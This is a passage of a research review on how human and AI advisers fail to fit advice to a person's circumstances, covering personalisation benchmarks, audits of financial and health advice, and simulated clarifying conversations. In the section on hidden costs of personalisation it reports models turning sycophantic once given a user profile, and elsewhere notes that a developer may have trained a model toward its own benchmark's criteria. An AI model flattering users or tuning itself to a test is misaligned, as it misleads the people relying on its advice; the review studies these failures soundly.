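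People in ordinary conversation have frequent chances to correct such mistakes, but the word-game players who wrote down their tips had none. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which speakers stopped about once every 1.4 minutes to clear up a possible misunderstanding.

Advisers must also realise that they lack information before they can ask for it. In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Misjudging our Influence on Others*, Rader (2015) examined whether advisers know what information they need to judge how much their advice influenced someone. They need to know what the advisee thought beforehand, because a student who takes a tutor's advice to study law may have been planning to do so all along, while one who doesn't take it may still have become much more inclined to study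 law. In two studies, advisers failed to recognise that they needed the advisee's earlier opinion unless Rader prompted them to think about why they would need it. A third study confirmed that advisers without this information judged their influence less accurately.

In a fourth study, Rader asked people to recall a time when they had given advice. Their willingness to advise again depended partly on how influential they thought they had been, even when they recognised that they had too little information to judge this. However, Rader's advisers needed the missing fact to assess themselves, not to improve their advice. The studies show that advisers can fail to notice gaps in what they know about the other person, but not how often such gaps lead to bad advice.

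### Which explanations hold up, and what they predict for a machine

These failures can occur without self-interest or haste. Camerer's students earned money by being accurate, and Tullis and Feder's students worked at their own pace. A machine that doesn't tire or earn commission could therefore still misjudge people, although Epley's results suggest that it would avoid the extra errors people make when hurried.

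The curse of knowledge is a well-supported tendency, because researchers have produced it by giving knowledge to randomly chosen people, but its size varies a lot between tasks. It is an imperfect explanation for contextual errors, because when a doctor overlooks the fact that a patient can't afford an inhaler, the patient has knowledge that the doctor lacks. The curse could still contribute indirectly if a doctor who knows that losing a job can affect treatment assumes that the patient knows this too and would mention a job loss if it mattered.

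If the curse of knowledge applies to language models, giving a model an answer will raise its estimate of how many users know that answer, and more knowledgeable models will explain too little. A model has no memories of being a beginner, which might make matters worse, though Hinds's experts had such memories and still misjudged beginners. But a model's training data include many questions written by beginners, which may be a better guide to what they find difficult than an expert's memory. Researchers can test the first prediction directly by giving models tasks like the violin one.

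Anchoring and adjustment has reasonable support, although Tullis and Feder's results count against it as a complete explanation. If it is right, more reasoning should help, because a long chain of thought lets a model keep correcting its first plausible answer. It is less clear what starting point the model would be adjusting from. The Canadian advisers could start from their own portfolios, but a model has no savings, rent or children. It might start from the kind of person who appears most often in its training data. If so, its advice would tend to suit a typical user.

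Lack of information is the best-supported explanation and depends least on human psychology, since neither a person nor a model could deduce the second tenant's rent arrears from the question alone. If this explanation is right, a model with no information about the user should gain little from reasoning for longer and much more from asking a question. If anchoring and adjustment is right, longer reasoning alone should help. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by separately varying how long the model reasons and which facts it is given about the user.

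Asking may also matter more for a machine than for a person, because users may be less likely to correct it. Abbaschian cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

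## Benchmarks that tell the model about the user

Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give the model a description of the user along with the question. This tests whether advisers give badly fitted advice only because they lack information. If so, a model that already has the facts about its user should advise that user well. These benchmarks measure how well a model weighs the facts and adapts to them. Researchers use simulated conversations to study whether it would have asked for them.

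### Picking the answer that fits

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model, given a user profile, a question and two possible answers, can pick the answer that suits that user better. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers used the profiles of 20 real people to create 1,700 invented ones, then picked 200 for the benchmark. Each has an occupation, a personality type, relationships, and habits in food, shopping and travel. Nine people judged the answers, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which they disagreed too much, which left 8,298 cases.

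Four of the reasoning models they tested have a close relative without reasoning training:

| Standard model | Score | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.6% | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.0% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 79.0% |

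DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, and made the "R1-Distill" models by training Qwen models on text R1 generated. With this many cases, chance can produce a gap of about a point, so only the Gemini pair shows a possible benefit. Size made more difference. Qwen2.5 scored 71.4% with 7 billion parameters and 77.6% with 32 billion, although most of that gain came between 7 and 14 billion.

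Tao and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not improve personalisation. Their results fit that conclusion, but the test left little room for a difference to appear. Nearly all the leading models, with or without reasoning, scored between 77% and 80%. On the hardest cases the human judges agreed with one another only moderately, so even an excellent adviser would often be marked wrong. On the easiest cases written for a particular user, a poor adviser could often pass, because choosing the answer that a scoring model rated as wordier would have been right 84% of the time.

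The profiles also consist largely of preferences. Another limitation is that picking an answer is easier than writing one. A model might recognise good advice for the tenant with rent arrears when the alternative is a plan to pay off the credit card, but still not think of the arrears when writing its own answer.

Two other studies compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In *MIRROR* (2026), two small Qwen3 models wrote text on behalf of particular users. With thinking on, the smaller model improved on two of three measures of similarity to the reference texts, and the larger one got worse on all three. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted individual people's survey answers from other data about them. Thinking changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points and made them 3 to 21 times slower. When the models had the fullest data, their predictions did follow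 people's real answers somewhat more closely with thinking on. Reasoning therefore helped little with either task. Both require a model to apply facts about one person, though neither involves giving advice.

### Working out the facts from hints

Reasoning seems to help more when the model has to work out what the user is like. When Tao and colleagues replaced the written profile with relevant snippets of material the user had been interested in, the models did about as well as they did with no information at all. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat to recover after skiing, but the snippets covered only a diet for losing fat.

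In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models have to infer preferences from hints in a user's past chats, and reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini did best. *PersonaMem-v2* attributes this to the models' reasoning, not their ability to handle long texts, but a comparison between different models is only indirect evidence that reasoning helps. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a closer comparison, between versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. On personalised questions about images and text, the standard version scored 56.7, or 63.8 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and the version trained to reason scored 67.2. The trained version gained 23.1 points on questions that combined images with text, but only 2.2 on purely visual ones, where the usual mistake was to misidentify the thing in the picture.

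These results may mean that reasoning helps a model combine scattered clues about a user but adds little when the facts are already written down. If so, reasoning would be of limited value to an adviser who has a complete profile and has to decide what follows from it.

The models tested in *PersonaMem-v2* also relied on stereotypes. They inferred a preference correctly about 49% of the time when it matched a common stereotype, 42% when it was neutral, and 33% when it went against one. Anchoring on a typical person would produce this pattern.

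### Refusing a request that is dangerous for one user

Some benchmarks directly test whether a model takes the user's circumstances into account. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which contains 157 profiles of people with a medical condition or a criminal record. It also contains 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people, each paired with a user for whom it would be dangerous. For example, a user with depression asks how much of the sleeping drug zolpidem would be dangerous, or a pregnant user tells a shopping agent to buy beer. The safety score is the share of these requests that the model refuses. A second score measures whether the model still fulfils 429 similar requests from users with no such history.

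The 18 models tested refused only 18.6% of the dangerous requests on average, although every user profile was available to them. They refused 42.7% of the requests that might assist a crime and 10.3% of those that threatened someone's physical health. A question about lighting a fire quickly may look a little suspicious from anyone, but an order for beer looks dangerous only if the model takes the pregnancy into account.

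The researchers then tried a chain-of-thought method with two prompts. The first gave the model only the user's profile and asked what a reply to this user should avoid. The second asked it to answer the request with that list in mind. Across 15 models, average safety rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while the share of harmless requests fulfilled fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it also fulfilled more of the harmless requests, so the gain did not come simply from refusing more often. Llama 3.1 70B's safety score rose from 18.4% to 40.0%.

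This is good evidence that extra steps can help a model use facts it already has. But four of the 15 models became less safe, and within the Qwen family the 72-billion-parameter model gained 16 points while the 7-billion-parameter model lost five. The first prompt also directed the model to reason about the user, and the gain may have come from that instruction. The study did not test models that reasoned at the same length about the request alone. It also included no reasoning models, so we don't know whether they would take the first step unprompted.

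Whether a model refuses is also a crude measure of how good its advice is. If a user with anorexia asks how long a person can go without eating, a model gets full marks for declining to answer, even if it never mentions the illness or where to get help.

### Health conversations

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and a grader checks that reply against criteria that doctors wrote for the conversation. In all, 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), AI models generated most of the conversations, a typical one has 11 criteria, and a reply can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. A reply can therefore get a high total score even if it is poorly tailored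 to the user.

A narrower part of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 criteria that several doctors had agreed on. Some of them cover "global health context", which includes things like the care available where the user lives. That makes them the closest thing in HealthBench to a test of circumstances. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 give the share of cases in which each model failed to adjust:

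| Model | Reasoning model? | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | Yes | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini with thinking | Yes | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 without thinking | No | 5.3% |
| o3 | Yes | 6.2% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.1% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7% |

These figures are the best evidence in this group that reasoning models can be very attentive to circumstances. GPT-5 with thinking did better than GPT-5 without it, and o1 did better than GPT-4o. But three reasoning models failed more often than the version of GPT-5 that does not think at length. That version failed 8.4 points less often than GPT-4o, while o1 failed only 6.6 points less often. The two versions of GPT-5 are also separate models, not one model with reasoning switched on and off. OpenAI designed both the benchmark and the models, so it could have trained GPT-5 to do what the criteria reward.

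HealthBench goes slightly further than the other benchmarks here by also giving credit for "context-seeking", which means noticing that important information is missing and asking for the most useful part of it. The conversation ends with the model's reply, so the test doesn't measure how the model would use the user's answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes context-seeking as still unreliable in 2025 models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that doctors disagreed about whether a reply met the criterion in 30.0% of context-seeking cases, compared with 22.5% overall. This was the highest rate for any of seven groups of criteria. Because doctors find context-seeking hard to judge, small differences between models on these items mean little.

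In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full HealthBench benchmark, o1 scored 41.8% and o3 scored 59.8%, a large rise that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Totals have changed little since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 58.3% on the full benchmark, 36.6% on a subset of hard conversations and 95.5% on Consensus. GPT-5.5 had scored 56.5%, 31.5% and 95.6%. These newer scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because they include a penalty for long replies, which tend to meet more criteria. Without the penalty, Astra scored 56.9%, with replies that averaged only about 1,760 characters. OpenAI believes that grading noise will soon hide further progress on HealthBench, and recommends a newer test for clinicians' questions, on which Astra scored 64.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8%. None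 of these totals separately measures how well the models tailor their replies.

For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to health conversations. A separate panel of doctors compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel found that the doctors who wrote replies more often failed to adapt to local healthcare or ask for missing context than GPT-5.5 Instant did. That model answers quickly instead of thinking at length, yet the company reports that it performs about as well as its thinking models on OpenAI's hardest health tests.

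If that holds up, a model can learn to adapt its advice without reasoning at length when it answers, and the failure common among human experts is not inevitable in AI. But OpenAI was assessing its own product and gave no failure rates. It also uses doctors' feedback to shape ChatGPT's replies, so the model had practice at satisfying the kind of people who graded it, whereas doctors don't usually write a single reply to a stranger.

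### Using facts that do not matter

A model can also overuse what it knows about a user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions with and without a user profile covering ten characteristics, such as age, job, finances and health. Many of the questions had the same answer for everyone. When a retired police officer asked how two measures of national income differ, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained them correctly and then compared one to crime statistics, "given your background as a retired police officer". When a teaching assistant who had inherited some money asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with condolences for the death of a grandparent.

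An AI grader scored how well each model kept such details out, with 100 meaning that it added none. When given a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. The spread suggests that adding these details depends on how developers train their models, and is not inevitable when models receive personal information. Many of the additions were only clumsy, but a profile also lowered accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions by up to 4.3%.

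Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a more serious problem for an adviser. On a scale where higher scores mean more resistance to sycophancy, the profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1 to 0.9. The researchers then reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the models were following the stated preference. An adviser should respect a preference about how to live, but these questions called for a neutral assessment.

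Wang and colleagues also found that models given a user's profile left out many options that would have been useful to that user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 34.2% of the useful options with a profile and 87.4% without one. This result is harder to interpret, because a good adviser narrows the choice. For one example question, the researchers counted all 13 options as useful for each of five quite different users, so a model that recommended only the best five would have scored badly. More worryingly, the options left out varied with characteristics such as gender and age.

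Asking the models to consider first whether the profile was relevant removed most of the unnecessary details, but it only partly reduced the sycophancy and restored few of the missing options. A model can evidently identify an irrelevant fact when told to check, and still give answers that favour what the user wants.

The studies of doctors' visits looked for circumstances that the doctor had ignored, so they cannot show whether doctors make the opposite mistake as often. It will remain unclear whether models and doctors fail in the same way until someone measures both errors in both groups.

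### Personal details in the chain of thought

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, studied whether reasoning makes this misuse worse. They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding about people other than the user. In one question, the model has to say what Kevin most likely feels when, after a few years in his job, he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The right answer is joy, whoever the user is. The researchers had removed any question whose answer human reviewers thought might depend on the reader's background, which left 33.

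Most models did worse when they also had a profile of the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with profiles of privileged users and to 77.4% with profiles of disadvantaged ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.8% to 81.6% and 76.6%, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, going from 69.7% to 69.0% and 68.2%. The profiles lowered R1's accuracy more, but even its lowest score was above V3's highest.

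R1's written reasoning seems to show why. The researchers found "persona distraction" in 70.7% of its wrong answers with a disadvantaged profile and 92.9% of those with a privileged one. However, they told the AI graders to count any use of the profile as distraction and showed them only wrong answers. R1 may have mentioned the profile just as often when it was right, in which case the mentions did not cause the errors. Another reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed distraction in less than 4% of its errors, and its score rose from 63.6% to almost 70% with a profile.

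Fang and colleagues also report that models were generally less biased between groups of users when thinking was switched on. In a second test, in which models recommended how to handle a difficult emotion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse recommendations to women than to men, and thinking cut the estimated gap from 0.102 to 0.036. But on the first test, Qwen3-4B was slightly less accurate for non-binary users than for men, and the gap was about 0.03 with or without thinking.

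## Audits that change the client and measure the advice

An audit of input sensitivity can test advice without an agreed answer, whereas a benchmark's designers must first decide what good advice would be. The experimenter changes one fact about the client, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the advice changes. In the debt example, an auditor would ask about the credit card and the bank loan with and without the £900 of rent arrears. If the model recommended the same order of repayment both times, it would fail, even if the auditor did not know the best plan for either tenant.

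An audit shows how much a fact about the client changes the advice, but someone still has to judge how much it should. That judgment is easy when a crucial fact has no effect or when one fact alone determines the advice, but results in between are open to argument.

### Which facts decide the portfolio

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients and described each by age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, time horizon and other facts. They made age, income and savings almost unrelated across these clients. Older people tend to have more savings, so an experimenter using real clients could not easily tell whether a model was responding to age or savings. Each model divided every client's money among the same 20 products, which ranged from savings accounts and government bonds to share funds and cryptocurrency. The models were GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and full-size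 GPT-5.4.

The models also explained their choices, but an explanation can mention a fact that made no difference. To find out what did, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted, from the client's facts, how much the language model would put into each type of investment. The simpler model shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction. If s_j is the share of the total weight that fact j carries, the concentration index is

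FC = Σ s_j²

Suppose one fact carries 0.7 of the weight and three others carry 0.1 each. The index is then 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. If all four carry 0.25, the index is 0.25. If one fact carries all the weight, the index is 1.

The index is meaningful only if the simpler model predicts the advice well. That model accounted for 88% of the variation in the amount GPT-4o put into equities, and the index was 0.78. Almost all of the index value came from the client's stated risk tolerance, which had a weight of 0.88. This is heuristic collapse, in which aggressive clients get equities, cautious clients get bonds, and the rest of the profile has little effect on the advice.

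| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, equities | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | Similarity between clients' portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 0.36 |

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight across most models. Their detailed results match that range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. The two larger GPT-5.4 models spread their weight more evenly. In the full GPT-5.4 model's advice on how much cash a client should hold, the client's liquid assets carried more weight than risk tolerance.

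These weights can make the imbalance look greater than it is. When the simpler model is a random forest, one of the two types Ross and Lo used, a fact's weight reflects the variance it explains, so a fact that changes the advice three times as much gets about nine times the weight. If the 88% weight is read this way, risk tolerance changed GPT-4o's allocation a little under three times as much as everything else combined. A high index can also be reasonable. GPT-4o's allocations to tax-advantaged accounts scored 0.70 because they depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal, and the available products included a college savings plan.

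Whether relying on risk tolerance is a mistake is also debatable. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected clients' risk tolerance and ability to bear risk but were rather insensitive to the investment horizon, and they judged the advice suitable. Ross and Lo cite a later study of 32 models that treats reliance on risk tolerance as broadly appropriate because it is central to portfolio theory. They reply that suitability standards require an adviser to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as the client's willingness to take it. A 60-year-old who enjoys risk but needs the money in two years cannot wait for the market to recover from a crash. The audit suggests that these models give much more weight to a client's stated willingness than to the circumstances that determine capacity.

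The last column of the table compares the portfolios of every pair of clients, p and q, product by product:

J(p, q) = Σ min(p_i, q_i) / Σ max(p_i, q_i)

Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0. If one client gets 60% in a share fund and 40% in a savings account, and another gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. GPT-5.4's portfolios were more alike across clients than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-5.4 drew on more of each client's facts, so a model can take many facts into account and still change its advice little in response. The score is also flawed because it counts arbitrary variation as tailoring. A model that picks different share funds for two similar clients for no good reason appears to tailor its advice more than one that picks the same fund for both.

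The advice did not become more personal when Ross and Lo required the models to look up interest rates and market conditions first. The similarity score rose for all three GPT-5.4 models, reaching 0.43 for the full model.

Ross and Lo compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but is also older and differs in size and training. They did not switch reasoning on and off, so the comparison cannot show whether reasoning spread the weight more evenly, made the portfolios more alike, or did neither.

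### When the same client gives a different answer

Relying on one answer is riskier if people don't answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Households chose from four answers, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave the profiles of 800 of these households to seven current models from five companies, once with each answer and with every other fact unchanged.

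The recommended percentage in equities moved by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for the households whose answer had changed. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' output explains little of the movement. The changes were about twice as large for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 or over.

Some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons, since the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews. But the models' advice changed just as much in a second sample, whose members had answered a similar question twice in six months with no crisis in between.

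In another test, the researchers gave the models 100 households and tried every answer from 0 to 10 for each. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no equities for any of the households, whatever their age or wealth. The models ran on their makers' default settings, so this audit does not isolate the effect of reasoning either, but it shows that heuristic collapse also occurs in newer models than those Ross and Lo tested.

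Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how far the advice ought to have moved, using a standard formula from psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which they took from the correlation between the two interviews (0.47). R² is the share of variation in answers that age, education, income and wealth can predict (0.21). These values give a λ of 0.33. An adviser should start from the attitude that the client's other facts predict, then move a third of the way towards the attitude the client states.

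By this standard the models moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. That figure depends on the strong assumptions that every change of answer is error and that the models' advice when told the answer is very reliable is their undiscounted view. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than any published figure the researchers know of for a single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would move about the right amount and the other six would still move 30% to 50% too far.

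Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them less sensitive to it. But for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in equities rose from 4% to 22%. In correcting for a noisy answer, the models may have overridden a real preference.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by an average of 33.5 points when the models advised without asking about it. When the model first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. The researchers wrote both the question and the replies, so the test does not show that a model would ask unprompted or that a real client would answer so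 clearly.

### Whether models project a portfolio of their own

The Canadian advisers' clients tended to hold what their advisers held. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) found a similar influence in an experiment where professional and lay advisers recommended portfolios for randomly assigned descriptions of investors. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios also affected their recommendations. In a 2026 study cited by Bakshi and colleagues, the same team found that a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

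Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, looked for projection in both people and models. They asked 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe, along with ChatGPT and Gemini, to choose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Advisers who held more equities were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Advisers' own holdings also predicted those of their real clients. This link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers, which counts against the idea that expertise makes people more self-centred.

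In one version of the experiment, the prompt gave the models a human adviser's personal details, including the adviser's investments. Gemini's advice then leaned strongly towards the adviser's portfolio, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the details. ChatGPT showed almost no projection in either version. A model seems able to project a portfolio only if the prompt supplies one.

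However, without the adviser's details, Gemini's recommendations averaged more than one step below the human advisers' on the seven-step scale, and ChatGPT's 0.2 of a step below. A client's portfolio therefore depends partly on which model the client asks, much as it depended in Canada on which adviser the client had. A model has no investments of its own that could explain its recommendations.

The later, published version of the study covered nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of them grouped clients into cautious portfolios and responded less than the human advisers to differences in clients' circumstances. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations, though it may not have given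 the same portfolios to the same clients. The advisers are also not a standard of correctness, since some of their apparent responsiveness may be projection or inconsistency.

Models responded three times as strongly as people in one study but less strongly than people in another. This may be because models respond strongly to an attitude that the client states and weakly to facts from which an adviser would have to infer one. The fictional wealthy clients were described by their age, wealth, experience and way of life, and the adviser had to judge their attitude to investment from these. An audit could test this explanation by describing the same clients with and without a stated risk tolerance.

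Models may still assume a particular kind of investor when they know little about the client. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked three older models to imagine being an individual investor and complete a broker's risk questionnaire 100 times. GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.7, which is moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored about 20. The scores fell to between 9 and 11 when the prompt described the investor as risk-averse, and rose to between 34 and 39 when it described the investor as risk-seeking. They also changed with the investor's age and wealth. GPT-4o scored 29.9 as an investor in their 20s and 19.9 as one in their 50s.

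The Canadian advisers' own tastes influenced their advice even when they had the client's details on a form, whereas a model's default seems to matter mainly when the prompt leaves something out. The evidence on models is indirect, because playing an investor is not the same as advising one. When the default does matter, it may suit some people better than others. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fedyk and colleagues in which models' investment preferences resembled those of younger people with high incomes.

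### Advice over a working life

Choukhmane and colleagues' study counts against the strongest version of heuristic collapse, in which models ignore everything but risk tolerance. About 1,000 US adults wrote requests for advice on spending and investing in their own words. The researchers then simulated people's financial lives. For each simulated year, they took a request from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, filled in the simulated person's details, and had the simulated person follow GPT-5.2's advice.

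The advice changed sensibly with age. Recommended equity holdings fell after 45, and nearly everyone who followed the advice had more than $10,000 in savings by 30. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results. So a model can account for age when it answers a request for advice that an ordinary person wrote.

GPT-5.2 was worse at combining facts. Its advice after a job loss led to sharp spending cuts even for people with enough savings to avoid them. It also favoured round numbers and fixed rules for withdrawing money in retirement. A more detailed prompt that set out the person's finances and mentioned planning over a lifetime reduced both problems. The problems were therefore partly due to what people wrote, although a good adviser would have asked about their savings before telling them to cut back.

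### Keeping the answer and changing the user

Kempermann and colleagues reversed the usual design in *Safe for Whom?*. They kept each answer as it was and changed the person it was for. The safety grade fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users, but the full results for GPT-5 show that it could also rise:

| What the grader knew about the user | Financial advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
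| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| High vulnerability | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The fall is an estimate of how much the safety of one standard answer varies from person to person, and so of how much less safe advice can be when an adviser doesn't find out who it is for. It does not show that GPT-5 ignored anyone, because GPT-5 did not know who was asking.

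The AI grader, OpenAI's o3, scored the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of the safeguards, then combined these scores into an overall grade. Its instructions let it add a point for users with strong resources and subtract one for users with several constraints. The instructions could therefore account for up to two points of the 2.6-point difference between the grades GPT-5's financial advice received for the least and most vulnerable users.

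Kempermann and colleagues used two rankings to choose which personal details to add to the questions in their second experiment. For each topic, 100 regular users of AI ranked 14 kinds of personal information by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same list by relevance to safe advice. The two top fives shared an average of 4.5 items on health topics and 3.75 on financial ones. Adding the top five facts narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the choice of ranking made no significant difference.

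The similar rankings suggest that users have a good idea of which facts matter, but people were predicting their own behaviour. Someone may rank health as the first thing to mention and still leave out a history of anorexia when asking how to lose weight.

### Facts that should not change the advice

Advice should change with a fact about the client only when that fact is relevant. Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or the equivalent for a woman. For the same request, GPT-5.2 recommended investing more in diversified share funds when the writer was labelled a man. The label's effect accounted for about a third of the overall difference between the advice men and women received, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. Labels for race made almost no difference.

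In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit of advice about quitting smoking. They invented 12 users, who were 16, 21, 40 or 68 years old and claimed to be novices, fairly well informed or experts. Each prompt gave a user's short self-description and asked one of four questions, such as "How do I quit smoking?" Six models answered each prompt five times with an added instruction and five times without it, which produced 2,880 responses. A program checked which of seven basic facts each response mentioned, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

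Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.2 facts and experts 2.7. One expert was a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked in secret. Claude Sonnet's reply focused on the shame that health workers feel about smoking and contained two of the seven facts. The models may be leaving out basics that experts would be expected to know, but a doctor can know that a drug exists without having considered taking it.

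Larger models did not consistently show a smaller gap between novices and experts. The gap was wider in Claude Sonnet than in the smaller Claude Haiku, but narrower in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so Yousefi and colleagues do not attribute the gap to expertise alone.

All six models named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to the 16-year-olds and 88% of those to the 40-year-olds. Some of this difference is appropriate, because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. But a model could still name them and explain why they are not the first choice at 16. The scoring program could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning.

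Pregnancy seemed to have little effect on how often the models named these medicines, although US guidance does not recommend them in pregnancy. When asked how to stop smoking while pregnant, the models named them in 62% to 90% of responses, about as often as they did otherwise. Some of those mentions may have been warnings, but the models may still have been adjusting too much to who the user claimed to be and too little to the user's medical situation.

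The added instruction set a "factual floor", requiring models to give every user the same core facts where relevant, in whatever tone or vocabulary suited that user. It reduced the age gap in naming prescription medicines by 25 to 62 percentage points. It also included a rule against recommending the medicines in pregnancy, and none of the responses that the researchers checked by hand broke it. But with the instruction, Grok 4.3's answers were half as long and contained fewer facts on the questions that did not concern pregnancy. Because the floor was the same at every age, it also led models to name adult medicines to teenagers. Yousefi and colleagues recommend a version that takes age into account, which would require its designers to decide in advance which differences between users matter.

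## Simulated conversations in which the model has to ask

Most benchmarks and audits of advice put the facts about the user in the prompt. HealthBench's context-seeking items reward a model for asking, but they stop once it has asked. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user, so researchers can see what the tested model asks about and whether the reply changes its answer.

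### Hidden preferences

In PrefDisco, the hidden facts are the user's preferences about explanations. Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests covering mathematics, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge and social situations. They paired each problem with ten invented users, for 10,000 combinations, and gave the user in each combination a weighted list of preferences. The simulated user answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing.

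The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, it had instructions to find out the user's preferences by asking, and up to five turns to do so. In the oracle condition, it received the full list of preferences at the start. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded how well each answer matched the preferences, and the researchers turned the three grades into one score:

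score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

A model scores 100 if it learns as much by asking as it would from the full list, and 0 if its questions achieve nothing. A negative score means its answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

One of the invented users is a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi who needs help with a percentage problem about a school party. She has 23 preferences, including pictures, analogies with gardening and a chance to try things out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generic answer received a grade of 2.82. In the discovery condition, the model asked whether she would like to go step by step, and she said yes. It then used its other question to confirm percentages that were already in the problem. Its final answer received 2.56. When given her full list of preferences, it compared the students to flowers in a bouquet and received 4.06. The score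 is therefore 100 × (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82), or about −21.

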